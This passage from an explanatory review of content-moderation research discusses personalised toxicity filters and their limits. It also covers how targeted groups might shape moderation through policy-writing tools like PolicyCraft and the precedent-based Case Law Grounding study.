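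Personal ratings therefore reduced the error by nearly a quarter, but a filter with an error of 20 points will still hide some things its user wanted to see. A written summary of the person's values helped less, with an error of 23.3 points. Raters' demographic and psychological traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so group membership would again be a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. Newer models may need fewer examples. The participants were judging requests to AI systems, and a filter for posts about their own group might be more or less accurate.

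For what one person reads, this is an attractive solution. It does not work as well for three decisions that affect everyone:

- **Training data.** A developer who removes a text before training a language model removes it for all future users. The developer can keep everyone's ratings for later personalisation, but still needs one rule for what the model learns from.
- **Shared spaces.** Hiding a threat from the person it targets does not stop anyone else from acting on it. Personal filters can also break up a conversation, because some people will see replies to comments that are invisible to them.
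- **Default behaviour.** A new user has not rated anything, and many people never change their settings. Someone has to choose what they see, and whose ratings to base that choice on.

Personal filters also put the work on the people who need them most. Rating 100 examples is tedious for anyone, but someone who wants protection from racist abuse would have to read a lot of it to train the filter.

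A community can set one filter for all its members, as many online forums do. That suits a forum that a targeted group runs for itself. In a forum for football fans, the majority would choose the filter, and the few gay or Muslim members would again be outvoted on what counts as offensive.

### Helping to write the policy

Members of a targeted group could instead help write the rules that raters apply. They might explain when a slur is acceptable, list common code words, or label a set of difficult examples. Other raters would then apply those rules to new texts, so the group would influence many labels without its members having to read and rate every post.

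*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a website for developing rules this way. People vote on whether specific cases should be allowed, regardless of the current policy, and discuss their reasons. They use the cases to criticise and revise the policy, then consider which version to adopt. The paper's main example is a university class, where nobody has to decide how much extra say a targeted group should get.

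Written rules can still leave raters unsure what to do. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tried using a community's past decisions as precedents. For each new post, their system finds the 15 most similar past cases. The rater marks which of them apply, and the decisions in those cases determine the new decision.

They tested this with 95 people from five groups. Three were Reddit communities deciding whether to remove comments. The other two were people who had often seen toxic posts online, split by whether they had been personally targeted. In four of the five groups, precedents matched the group's own decisions or average ratings 16 to 23 percentage points more often than written guidelines did. When a language model chose the precedents, the improvement was 21 to 33 points.

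For people who had been personally targeted, the gains were 19 points with human raters and 21 with the language model. The gain with the model suggests that a judge outside a group can apply the group's precedents. But people who have been targeted online do not necessarily belong to the same social group, and those targeted for different reasons may have little in common. The guidelines for the toxicity task were also general instructions from an earlier study, so the experiment did not compare precedents with rules the group had written.

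The precedents produced these gains only when they were binding. Raters also gave their own verdicts after seeing the past cases, but in the four groups that had benefited, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. The exception was a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, where raters' own verdicts did better than guidelines but binding precedents did not clearly do so. In most of the groups, the method worked best when raters had the least freedom to depart from earlier decisions. If a targeted group made those earlier decisions, it would indirectly decide the new labels too.

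This could still be better than asking a few members to rate each new text. A larger panel can discuss a precedent before adopting it, and people outside the group can see the decision and argue against it. But the platform has to decide who speaks for the group and what to do when two groups' precedents conflict. It also needs a way to overturn old decisions as language changes, or a ruling against a slur could stay in force long after the group has reclaimed it. New code words are also a problem, because a search for similar cases may return posts that use the word innocently.

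*Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2025) reviewed studies in the related area of counterspeech (replying to hateful posts instead of removing them) and found that researchers now consult affected people less than they used to. Its authors held focus groups with five organisations that work against online gender-based violence and used their feedback to make recommendations, but did not test whether following the recommendations improves results. These organisations also may not know what other groups need.

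A platform could also turn its moderators' decisions on disputed texts into precedents, so that they would not have to settle the same dispute every day. It would need to involve the targeted group first, because otherwise one mistaken decision by outsiders could determine the label of every similar post later.
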